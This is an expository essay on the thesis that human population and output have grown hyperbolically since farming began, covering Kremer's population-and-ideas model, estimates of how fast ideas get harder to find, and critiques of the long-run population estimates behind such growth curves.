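# The history of civilisation since farming as a slow singularity: arguments and criticisms

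## What the slow-singularity thesis claims

The slow-singularity thesis is that human population and output have grown in one long, self-reinforcing acceleration since people began to farm. For most of that time, the acceleration was far too slow for anyone to notice. The Industrial Revolution, on this view, was part of the same acceleration as the spread of wheat and the first cities, but came when growth had become fast enough to notice within a lifetime.

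The thesis has no canonical author, and its parts come from people who mostly were not working together on a theory of history. The French writer François Meyer proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism for the acceleration, in which more people have more ideas and better ideas support more people. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of the same family to the value of world output.

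The closest thing to a formal statement of the thesis is what Garfinkel (2020), a sceptic, called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis: from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the economic growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He tested it in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little evidence for it.

### Growth, output and subsistence

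A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and a doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, and one growing at 0.1 percent doubles in about 700. Over thousands of years, doubling times are easier to think with because the percentages become very small.

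The thesis usually concerns gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman starts his main series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. He gets this figure by multiplying a population estimate of 4 million by $400 a head, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The series ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, twice the level of 2000.

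Multiplying population by subsistence income is a defensible way to estimate early output if the early world was a Malthusian economy, where gains in output lead to more people rather than higher incomes. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) describes this regime as one in which technology progresses slowly and population grows in proportion, so output per person stays roughly constant. A better plough, for example, leads to a bigger village whose people are about as poor as their grandparents were. According to Roodman, most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800.

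Until about two centuries ago, growth in GWP was almost entirely population growth, so for that period the thesis is about how many people there were. Anyone who takes "growth" to mean rising income per person will think the thesis obviously false for about 98 percent of the period it covers. Garfinkel defines his hypothesis in terms of total output for this reason.

Farming began in southwest Asia roughly 11,000 years ago, and people in several other regions took it up independently. Cities and writing appeared in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BCE. Industrialisation began in Britain in about 1750 and then spread. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, when Roodman wrote. It fell because of the demographic transition, the change from high to low death and birth rates, after which richer societies no longer have more children. Growth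 in total output slowed less, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up with richer ones.

### The four claims

The thesis bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

1. Growth rates have risen since farming began (the acceleration claim).
2. One self-reinforcing process caused the rise (the single-process claim).
3. The Industrial Revolution belongs to that process (the continuity claim).
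4. The process points to a further, much larger acceleration (the extrapolation claim).

Hardly anyone disputes that growth was faster at the end of the record than at the start. On Roodman's figures, GWP doubled about once every 1,300 years between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and about once every 30 years between 1820 and 2019. But the two averages would be much the same if growth had stayed at one low rate until the eighteenth century and then jumped. For the thesis to hold, the growth rate must also have risen within the farming era, before any factories existed, and the figures for that period are the weakest.

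The single-process claim is about causes, so growth data alone cannot establish it. The argument for it usually starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use each invention. This creates a feedback loop in which the human economy grows faster as it gets larger.

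Someone could accept the feedback loop between people and ideas and still reject the continuity claim. The loop might have run through the whole farming era, but industrialisation might also have required something quite different, such as coal, a new kind of science or an unusual set of institutions. The Industrial Revolution would then have its own causes, with the older acceleration as background. The continuity claim is therefore the part of the thesis that conflicts most directly with ordinary economic history, which treats the Industrial Revolution as needing a special explanation.

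The extrapolation claim is the easiest to separate from the other three. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepts that simple mathematical functions describe the long acceleration surprisingly well, but sees no reason to expect an unprecedented burst of technology at the end of the curve. He sees more reason to expect an inflection point, after which change gradually slows. Roodman cautiously leans the other way. He expects some sort of economic explosion if the long pattern continues, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, but he also takes the pattern as a sign of instability that could end in collapse.

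### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument depends on the difference between exponential growth and growth whose percentage rate rises. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. People often use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", which is true only in absolute terms, because each doubling adds twice as much as the one before. If world output had grown exponentially between Roodman's first value, for 10,000 BCE, and his last, for 2019, it would have doubled roughly every 780 years, but the last doubling took 19 years.

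Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as a power of size, so that size would reach infinity in a finite time.

If a population first doubles in 5,000 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the second takes 2,500 years, the third 1,250 and the fourth 625. These four add up to 9,375 years, and the total never passes 10,000 however many doublings follow. After ten doublings, about 9,990 years have passed and the population is 1,024 times its original size. The remaining doublings, which are infinite in number, all happen within the last ten years. Under exponential growth with the same first doubling, the population would be only four times its original size after 10,000 years.

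The example also shows why a singularity could be slow. During that first doubling, the population grows by about 0.014 percent a year. A person who lived to sixty would have seen it rise by less than 1 percent, which a single bad harvest could more than undo. The doubling time doesn't drop below three centuries until 9,500 of the 10,000 years have passed.

The acceleration claim could be entirely true without the curve reaching infinity at any particular date, because shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes 5,000 years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. Growth speeds up forever, but the total time grows without limit (the sum is the harmonic series), so there is no date by which the doublings are over. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution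 of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, that an influential model by the demographer Ronald Lee can grow ever faster without reaching a singularity.

An equation makes the hyperbolic case exact. Von Foerster and his colleagues used it for population in 1960, and Roodman uses it for GWP:

growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as Garfinkel words the hypothesis and as Kremer's model predicts for population. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth.

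Each time the quantity doubles, size^B is multiplied by 2^B, so the growth rate at every stage of the new doubling is 2^B times what it was at the matching stage of the previous one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. When B is positive, that factor is below 1, so the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum. If the first doubling takes T years, all of them are over after T / (1 − 2^(−B)) years. Solving the equation gives the same date, since a curve starting from size y becomes infinite after 1 / (s × B × y^B) years.

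With a first doubling of 5,000 years, different exponents give these results:

| Growth exponent B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years until all doublings are over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | about 75,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | about 15,800 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000 |

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that exponent, output has to grow to about three and a half times its size before the growth rate doubles. Growth accelerates much more slowly than in the worked example, where B = 1, but it still reaches infinity in finite time. Evidence against B = 1 therefore doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth with a smaller positive B. To refute hyperbolic growth altogether, a critic has to show that B was close to 0.

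A hyperbola also has no corner. Plotted on ordinary axes, it looks like a hockey stick, nearly flat and then nearly vertical, so there seems to be a moment when "everything changed". Where that moment seems to fall depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The hockey-stick graph of world output therefore can't show whether the Industrial Revolution was a break or part of a continuous acceleration, though people often present it as proof of a break. A sudden switch from slow to fast exponential growth would produce much the same picture as a hyperbola.

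### Three senses of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity", several of which writers tend to conflate. Three of them are relevant to the slow-singularity thesis.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which a curve becomes infinite, as the hyperbola in the example does after 10,000 years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated such a date for world population and, evidently joking, announced it as Friday 13 November 2026. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, believe progress will literally become infinite. He also complains that critics assume the mathematical meaning whenever the word is used and dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Both he and Roodman quote a more useful interpretation by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat the infinity as an idealisation.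 On their reading, the real system never becomes infinite, but the approach of the date is a warning that the system is about to change regime.

In the horizon sense, a singularity is a point past which prediction fails. Vinge (1993) popularised this meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought the singularity depended on the creation of minds greater than human ones, and that people would then have to discard their models because "a new reality rules". Vinge traced the word to a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in the 1950s about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect, which puts von Neumann closer to the slow-singularity thesis than Vinge.

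In the rupture sense, a singularity is a change so deep that life after it hardly resembles life before it. The economic historian Brad DeLong uses the word this way in Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, where language, agriculture and writing each count as one. Such a change can take centuries and doesn't require a curve that goes to infinity. Sandberg's survey also allows singularities to be fast or slow, on timescales from those of computers to those of history.

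The four claims rely on these meanings to different degrees. The acceleration claim needs none of them, because a growth rate can rise without reaching infinity at a particular date. The single-process claim uses the mathematical sense once its defenders assume feedback strong enough to keep B above 0. The continuity claim uses the rupture sense. It holds that daily life can change beyond recognition, as it did for farm labourers who moved to Manchester, while the equation governing growth stays the same.

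The extrapolation claim starts from the mathematical sense, treating the date at which the curve reaches infinity as a signpost, but its defenders often then shift to the horizon sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI (2007), a research institute concerned with AI, pointed out that the strong versions of the popular singularity ideas contradict one another. A forecaster who reads dates off a smooth curve assumes that the future is predictable, and so cannot extend the same curve past a point where all prediction is supposed to fail. At most, a hyperbola could give a rough date for that point, but it could not describe what comes after.

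### The rival readings

Three other accounts of the same history compete with the thesis. Hanson (2000) divides the past into growth modes, eras such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a single step up in growth at the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a long hyperbolic trend. The statistician Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, holds that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918.

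## Theory: why a larger population might speed up growth

The rival readings disagree about whether any single process could have kept growth accelerating for ten thousand years. The main candidate is the feedback loop between people and ideas. Kremer built his model of this loop from two older theories. Thomas Malthus thought that the level of technology limits how many people the land can feed, and Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon thought that a larger population has more inventors. These ideas can explain accelerating growth only when combined, and only under certain conditions.

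### Kremer's model step by step

The model starts with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. In Kremer's, a population p works a fixed amount of land with technology A:

output = A × p^(1 − m) × land^m

Here m is land's share of output, roughly the fraction that landowners would collect as rent. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually get less than half the crop, and some work in even very poor economies is not farming. Because the amount of land is fixed, he sets it to 1, so income per person is A × p^(−m). If m is one-third and technology stays the same, multiplying the population by eight halves income per person.

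Kremer then adds the Malthusian assumption. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below, so income always comes back to ȳ. Technology therefore determines the size of the population:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/m)

At m = 1/3, population is proportional to the cube of technology. If farmers find a way to get 10 percent more from every field, the population ends up 33 percent larger and as poor as before. Population grows 1/m times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this case.

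The last assumption concerns where technology comes from. Ideas are nonrival, so everyone's inventions add to the same A. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that a typical invention raises technology by a percentage and not by a fixed amount. Then

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/m times as fast as technology,

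growth rate of p = (g / m) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with a growth exponent B of 1.

The 10 percent improvement left the world with 33 percent more people, who have 33 percent more ideas each year, so the next 10 percent improvement takes only three-quarters as long. If the first took 1,000 years, the second takes about 750 and the third about 560, and the infinite series ends after about 4,000 years. If technology had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would have grown only exponentially. The growth of animal populations with a limited food supply slows as they fill their habitat, because animals don't invent anything that would enlarge it.

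Many large populations have been poor and not especially inventive, which seems to count against the model. Kremer replies partly that ideas spread, so the relevant population is everyone whose inventions can eventually reach a place. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer because it could use technology invented in other countries. Kremer also considers whether crowding makes people poorer and therefore less inventive. With a land share of one-third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the model, this problem doesn't arise over the long run, because population grows only after better technology can support more people, and income stays the same. This reply works over millennia, but Kremer concedes that over shorter periods differences in institutions may matter more than population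 size.

Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date. Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, explains why the model must fail well before then. It assumes that population keeps up with output, but people can only reproduce so fast. Eventually output grows faster than population can, income per person rises and stays up, and the Malthusian economy ends. Kremer's fuller version allows for this by letting population respond to income at a finite speed and letting population growth slow once people are rich enough, which eventually brings on a demographic transition. The full model therefore predicts a long acceleration followed by an escape from subsistence. A defender of the slow-singularity thesis can identify the Industrial Revolution with that escape, in which case the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause.

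### If ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple model assumes that the thousandth invention is as easy to make as the tenth. But people probably find the easiest ideas first, and later ones may take more effort for the same percentage gain. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation for this, and Kremer adopted it in the same 1993 paper. In slightly different symbols:

growth rate of A = g × p^λ × A^(−β)

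The exponent λ describes how the output of ideas responds to the number of people. If λ is 1, doubling the population doubles the output of ideas. λ is lower if people duplicate one another's work, and higher if they stimulate one another, as Kuznets suspected from the concentration of innovation in cities. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find, and if β is 1, a constant population adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

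While income stays at subsistence, A is proportional to p^m, so A^(−β) is proportional to p^(−βm). Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of population proportional to p^(λ − βm), and therefore:

B = λ − β × (land's share of output)

Growth accelerates only if B is above 0, which requires β to be less than λ divided by land's share. With λ at 1 and a land share of one-third, β must be below 3. The 10 percent improvement raises the population by 33 percent, but if β is 3, it also makes the next improvement 33 percent harder to find, so the extra people only just offset the added difficulty. Population then grows exponentially and income never rises above subsistence. If β is above 3, growth continues but keeps slowing, and again, as Groth shows, income never rises above subsistence.

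When land's share of production is smaller, a given improvement in technology can support more extra people, so there are more people to look for new ideas as these become harder to find. The table gives B for λ = 1 and two land shares. Kremer uses the smaller share in an example that includes capital.

| β | What it means | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas get no harder to find (Kremer's simple model) | 1 | 1 |
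| 1 | Each person adds a constant amount to technology | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Break-even at a land share of one-third | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3.4 | Modern estimate for the United States | −0.13 | 0.66 |

Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B would correspond to a β of about 1.35 at the larger land share.

Small choices in setting up the model can also determine whether growth accelerates. Groth points out that Daron Acemoglu's growth textbook presents two special cases of the model, one with accelerating growth and an eventual take-off, and one with constant population growth and no take-off. In the second, each person adds a constant amount to the stock of ideas, but output rises only as a small power of that stock. With a land share of one-third, the power is one-third, so this is exactly the break-even case in the table, where β is 3. Groth thinks the choice was arbitrary, and that acceleration occurs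 over a much wider range of values than the textbook's readers would expect.

### What modern estimates of β imply

The estimate in the last row of the table comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They divided the growth rate of American productivity (output for given inputs, the modern counterpart of A) by the amount of research effort. The result, research productivity, fell by 5.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. The United States therefore had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. American productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, so each 1 percent gain in technology made the next gain more than 3 percent harder. In their working paper, they estimate β at 3.4.

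With that number and a land share of one-third, Kremer's loop is slightly too weak to make growth accelerate. This helps explain Garfinkel's first objection to the model in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and that the result depends on how the parameter is estimated.

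Kremer's own method gave a β of only 0.6, with λ at 1.2. He derived these values by requiring the model to produce a B of 1, as he found in the historical population record, and to fit modern productivity growth of 2 percent a year alongside population growth of 1 percent. Because the calibration assumes a B of 1, it can't count as independent support for that value.

The two methods also measure different inputs. Kremer counted people, while Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which has grown much faster. According to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, the United States has 23 times as many researchers as in 1930, but economic growth has not risen. Bloom and colleagues' method is better on this point, because counting only people misses most of the increase in research effort and makes ideas seem easier to find than they are.

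Assuming that researchers duplicate one another's work doesn't help Kremer's case either. Only the ratio of β to λ can be inferred from steady modern growth, so a lower λ implies a proportionally lower β, and the sign of B stays the same. With a land share of one-third, the break-even ratio is 3, which lies between Kremer's 0.5 and the 3.4 from Bloom and colleagues.

That is a narrow margin, though, and it depends on a land share that Kremer thought generous. At a share of one-quarter, B would be 0.15, and the economy would slowly accelerate. The estimates of β also vary enormously from one field to another. Bloom and colleagues report 0.2 for computer chips, between 0.9 and 1.8 for American listed firms, and as much as 7.2 for corn yields. Crops are perhaps the closest thing in their data to what early farmers were trying to improve, and six of the eight crop estimates are above 3. (The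 other two are for cotton, and one of those is negative, meaning that improvements got easier to find.)

The β for chips is low, even though chip research is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. In the version published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues report that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips also improved by about 35 percent a year, and β measures how much harder the search gets for each percentage gain in technology, not for each year.

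A bigger worry is that β, estimated from American research since 1930, may not apply to farmers in 3000 BCE. Some fields seem to get easier before they get harder. Research productivity in cancer, for example, rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also objects that research can become less productive without ideas becoming scarcer. If the cause is something specific to modern research, the modern β is a poor guide to the Neolithic.

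Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that ideas are getting "harder" only under the specification that Bloom and colleagues chose, and that it's not obvious why this should be the benchmark. Their specification measures progress in percentages, so researchers who added the same absolute amount every year would appear to be getting worse. Percentages are the right measure for this question because B is about percentage growth, though they may be a poor way to judge scientists. The modern estimates show that a growing population doesn't guarantee acceleration, but they don't show that B was zero in the farming era.

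### Institutions, education and crowding

Kremer's simple model treats a person in 5000 BCE and a person in 1900 as equally likely to invent something. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, kept the feedback between population and ideas but dropped this assumption. In his model, some fraction of output rewards inventors, through patents, prizes or patrons, and the same fraction of the workforce looks for ideas. He calls increases in this fraction improvements in property rights.

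Jones simulated an economy from 25,000 BCE to the twentieth century, over which the number of new ideas per year rose by a factor of 110,000. He split the rise into three parts, which multiply together:

| Source of the rise in yearly ideas | Factor |
|---|---|
| More people to draw inventors from | 108 |
| Spillovers from earlier discoveries | 4 |
| Better property rights | 245 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, population accounts for about 40 percent of the rise, spillovers for 12 percent and property rights for 48 percent. The feedback loop through population was therefore important, but property rights, which lie outside it, mattered slightly more.

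The factor of 245 comes from fitting the model to the population record, not from directly measuring how much patents or courts improved. Jones introduced changes in property rights, along with a temporary fall in productivity such as a war or famine might cause, to make the simulation match that record exactly. The size of the change therefore depends on the rest of the model being right. The model also doesn't explain why property rights improved. If larger societies tend to develop better ones, part of the 245-fold change is due to population.

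In Jones's model, technical progress competes with the diminishing returns from limited land. He assumes that technical progress can outpace them, which in the notation used here requires B > 0. The same inequality decides both whether a Malthusian economy accelerates and whether it can ever sustain rising incomes. Given that assumption, Jones finds that something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of parameter values, but its date is not. In the model, it would have come more than 300 years later without the large improvements in property rights in the twentieth century. These findings fit a loose version of the thesis, but they make it harder to justify inferring dates from a growth curve.

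Galor and Weil add education to the explanation. In their model, as *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) summarises it, technological progress eventually upsets the Malthusian balance and leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. The economy moves from slow technical progress and slow population growth to fast economic growth with a population that barely grows or even shrinks. The model produces this shift without any change in its rules, so a sharp break in the historical record does not by itself show that something new caused it.

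Not every growth model works this way. Jones contrasts Galor and Weil's model, which makes an industrial revolution look inevitable from the beginning, with Robert Lucas's, in which one occurs only if something outside the model raises the return on education and skills. Theorists tend to dislike such outside causes because they leave the most interesting event unexplained, but Jones thinks a historian might find one entirely appropriate, given how property rights and science-based research developed.

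Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population growth leads to new technology because people adopt new methods when there are too many of them for the old methods to feed. In her theory, the number of potential inventors plays no part. *Biogeography and Economic Development* describes Kremer's model as an attempt to combine Malthus with Boserup, but that description better fits Ronald Lee's earlier model. Kremer objects to Boserup's theory that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have made people less inventive, whereas income and the pace of technical change rose together. His objection is strongest for the period since 1800. In the Malthusian era, when income hardly moved, both theories predict that a larger population would have brought more innovation.

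Kremer's and Boserup's theories make different predictions when land and people increase together. If two equally crowded islands of the same size come into contact, twice as many people share ideas, but the pressure on the soil stays the same. This should speed up Kremer's loop but not Boserup's. Kremer's comparison of isolated land masses therefore bears more directly on the choice between the theories than the world population curve does.

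### How much of early growth was invention?

Garfinkel also objects that the model probably overstates the role of innovation before industrialisation. Based on his reading about China between about 200 and 1800, he attributes much of the growth there to new crops, such as early-ripening rice from Champa (in present-day Vietnam) and later maize and potatoes from the Americas. He attributes much of the rest to turning marshes into paddies, terracing hillsides, wider markets and changes in property rights. Better machines and farming practices seem to have mattered less. For farming societies in general, he adds accumulated capital, such as draft animals, as a source of growth.

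Capital is only a minor problem for the model. When Kremer includes it, land's share of output falls, which pushes B closer to λ. Land clearance is a more serious problem, because the model treats land as fixed. Draining a marsh feeds more people without any new idea. Those people may then have ideas of their own, but population growth doesn't speed up clearing in the way it is supposed to speed up invention, and the land available to clear eventually runs out.

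Crops are harder to classify. A variety of rice is nearly a nonrival idea, since someone had to breed it and farmers can multiply the seed and pass it on. But China got maize because ships had crossed the Atlantic, not because it had many inventors. Garfinkel considers that exchange of species something of a fluke, though one could also, Garfinkel allows, see it as a result of technological progress.

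Roodman gives the best reply, which is that Kremer's A already includes institutions and culture, because economists use "technology" for whatever affects how much a society gets out of its inputs. Institutions and culture could plausibly improve faster with more people, because there would be more societies trying out different arrangements, sometimes by accident, and setting examples for the others. Inventions such as the printing press can also improve institutions. On this reading, wider markets and better property rights are part of the feedback loop between population and technology.

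Garfinkel doubts that institutions and culture change by accumulating ideas. He thinks the forces that shape them are mostly structural. To illustrate his concern, he imagines a much larger Earth in 10,000 BCE with as many people as ours had in 2020, all of them foragers, though he admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, the model implies that these foragers would soon have faster economic growth than we do, because they would have as many people and all the easy discoveries would still be ahead of them.

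Roodman's reply answers the objection that the model is only about gadgets, but it makes the model harder to test. If A covers everything that raises output, nobody can check the theory by counting inventions. The claim that A grows with population becomes a guess about many different processes, some of which, such as printing, look much more like shared ideas than others, such as the fall of a dynasty.

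Bouscasse (2025) estimates that productivity in England didn't grow at all between 1250 and 1590, and then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800. But a model in which technology is always improving requires very little improvement before 1600. In the figures that Kremer used, world population rose from 360 million in 1200 to 545 million in 1600. With a land share of one-third, technology had to improve by only 15 percent in those four centuries, or about 0.35 percent a decade. Zero growth in England is weak evidence against even that, since other places could have improved while England didn't.

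Anton Howes, an economic historian who commented on Garfinkel's essay, points out that each improvement from any of these sources gives growth a boost that eventually runs out. Once every suitable farm has a tractor, tractors add nothing more to growth, and a conqueror sooner or later runs out of land. The apparently smooth growth curve is a series of such boosts, and growth speeds up only if they arrive more often or get bigger. Kremer's model offers a reason for them to arrive more often, but a run of large, unrelated boosts would also speed up growth.

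The population record alone can't separate these explanations. Kremer notes that a growth rate proportional to population is compatible with many combinations of λ and β, including one in which population has no effect on invention but existing technology speeds it up strongly enough (λ = 0 and β = −3, at a land share of one-third). He uses modern data to rule this case out. It implies that when technology doubles, its growth rate rises eightfold, but technology doubled after the Second World War without any such rise. He can't rule out from the time series that β was strongly negative until recently, though he finds that less plausible than a theory in which research needs people.

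The loop between people and ideas could have produced a slow acceleration from the first farms onwards if extra output led to extra people, ideas spread, and new ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly for the growing number of searchers. These conditions are plausible for a farming world. But with a modest change in β or in land's share, the same equations produce steady growth at subsistence, and we can't tell from the equations alone which of the two happened.

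## Where the long-run population and output figures come from

Testing whether growth accelerated during the farming era requires population figures, but for most of that era nobody counted people. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth, so they cover roughly the last 2 percent of the era's 12,000 years. Earlier figures are estimates, and the best-known growth curves are mostly based on the same ones.

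The usual starting point is a table of world population that Kremer assembled, covering one million BCE to 1990. For dates before 10,000 BCE, he used estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. From 10,000 BCE to 1900 he relied on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and after that mostly on United Nations yearbooks. Charles Jones used Kremer's figures in his simulation of the Industrial Revolution. Hanson used them indirectly, but replaced Deevey's figures with more recent ones.

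Kremer joined Deevey's estimates to those of the *Atlas* at 10,000 BCE, where the two disagree. His table uses the *Atlas* figure of 4 million, but he calculated growth over the preceding 15,000 years from Deevey's numbers, which imply about 5.3 million. If he had calculated it from Deevey's 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE to the *Atlas*'s 4 million, growth would have been 0.0012 percent a year instead of 0.0031. Kremer handled the join carefully, but other people's series contain worse ones. In *World population 500BC*, Collins found that a surge of population around 400 BCE in a widely used series came from inserting one author's figure into another's sequence.

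The evidence behind the figures varies a great deal by period:

| Period | World population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BCE | Guess from forager densities and habitable area | Assumption of near-subsistence |
| 10,000 to 400 BCE | Guess, with round growth rates | Assumption, or inference from population growth |
| 400 BCE to 1500 | Mostly guesses, with better evidence for China | Assumption, or inference from population growth |
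| 1500 to 1820 | Inference from records in parts of Europe, guesses for much of the rest | Assumed growth rates, or inference from population growth |
| Since 1820 | Censuses in a growing number of countries | Maddison's estimates |

### Guesses about early populations

McEvedy and Jones based their estimate of 4 million on the population density of gorillas, which is about one per square kilometre. They assumed a tenth of that density for early humans, who ate meat, because land supports fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters. They supposed that *Homo erectus* could live on a quarter of its 68-million-square-kilometre range, which gives 1.7 million individuals. Later humans lived at the same density but spread into the far north, the Americas and Australia. This roughly doubled their territory and, with some contribution from a better climate, brought the total close to 4 million.

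The number has some basis, since Aboriginal Australians and other modern foragers lived at about the density that McEvedy and Jones assumed. But it is an estimate of how many people the land could have held. It also assumes, as they acknowledged, that almost all growth before farming came from people moving into new places. So the slow growth at the start of Kremer's table isn't evidence that foragers were getting better at feeding themselves, apart from whatever they had to invent to survive the cold.

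The figures for the next period, 10,000 to 400 BCE, are no better supported. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for it all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. They look as if they were generated by a rule. According to an encyclopedia entry at EPFL, a Swiss university, McEvedy and Jones had population grow by half in the fifth millennium BCE and then double every millennium until 1000 BCE. Kremer's table accordingly goes from 5 million people in 5000 BCE to 7, 14, 27 and then 50 million in 1000 BCE.

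The table's population figures for 4000 to 1000 BCE follow exponential growth at a little under 0.07 percent a year. If B were 1, the growth rate should have risen sevenfold along with population, but in the table it falls slightly. Because the steady rate is an assumption, this is weak evidence against the slow-singularity view, and defenders can't treat the three millennia as three separate observations.

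### Guinnane's critique

McEvedy and Jones give figures country by country from 400 BCE onwards. They were frank about how little they knew, writing that they hadn't pulled figures out of the sky, then adding, "Well, not often." Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The two men expected academics to find the book irritating.

Economists have mostly ignored warnings about these estimates. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (*Journal of Economic History*), objected that many of them are little more than guesses and that results based on them are unreliable. McEvedy and Jones gave early figures for Germany and the Maghreb, though they wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing at all to go on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century. Their series for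 Burma starts in 400 BCE, but the data they had were a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

From the atlas's text and graphs, Guinnane identified four ways McEvedy and Jones seem to have filled gaps in the data. They projected backwards from the first census, usually without the records of births, deaths and migration that make this reliable. They assumed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They gave the same growth rate to places that seemed similar, and they estimated how many people a place could feed from the kind of economy it had. In their figures, 35 percent of countries exactly doubled in population between the years 1 and 1000, and Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900.

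When McEvedy and Jones copied an error from one country to its neighbours, it pushed all of those estimates in the same direction, so the errors add up in the world total. Errors in independent guesses would have partly cancelled, because some guesses would have been too high and others too low.

Their figures also do badly where there is something to check them against. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed the population of England by working back from the 1841 census with estimates of births, deaths and migration. Guinnane compared their growth rates for England and Wales with those in the *Atlas*:

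| Period | McEvedy and Jones, percent a year | Wrigley and Schofield, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Growth slows after 1700 in the *Atlas* but picks up in the reconstruction. The *Atlas* therefore has the change in growth backwards for one of the best-documented countries in the world. This matters because the slow-singularity thesis is a claim about changes in growth.

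Guinnane's criticism most relevant to the thesis concerns circularity. McEvedy and Jones defended their low world total for the year 1 partly by saying that it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that, according to them, everyone accepted as the best description of population growth. So anyone who fits a curve to their totals is partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's prior belief about the curve. The low total helps the thesis, because it makes growth look slower before the year 1 and faster after it. This is so even though their belief, if they meant "exponential" strictly, would seem to count against an accelerating growth rate.

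### How far the estimates are independent

Most published series of world population look alike, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because many share the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) compared six series and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Most authors slightly modified earlier estimates, which were themselves modifications of older ones, so some fairly recent series contain figures that are 40 to 100 years old. McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas* relied heavily on work from 1948. HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, is essentially the *Atlas* with better modern figures and some regional additions. Newberry still judged HYDE the best available source from 5000 BCE onwards, but found the quality of all the long-run estimates surprisingly poor.

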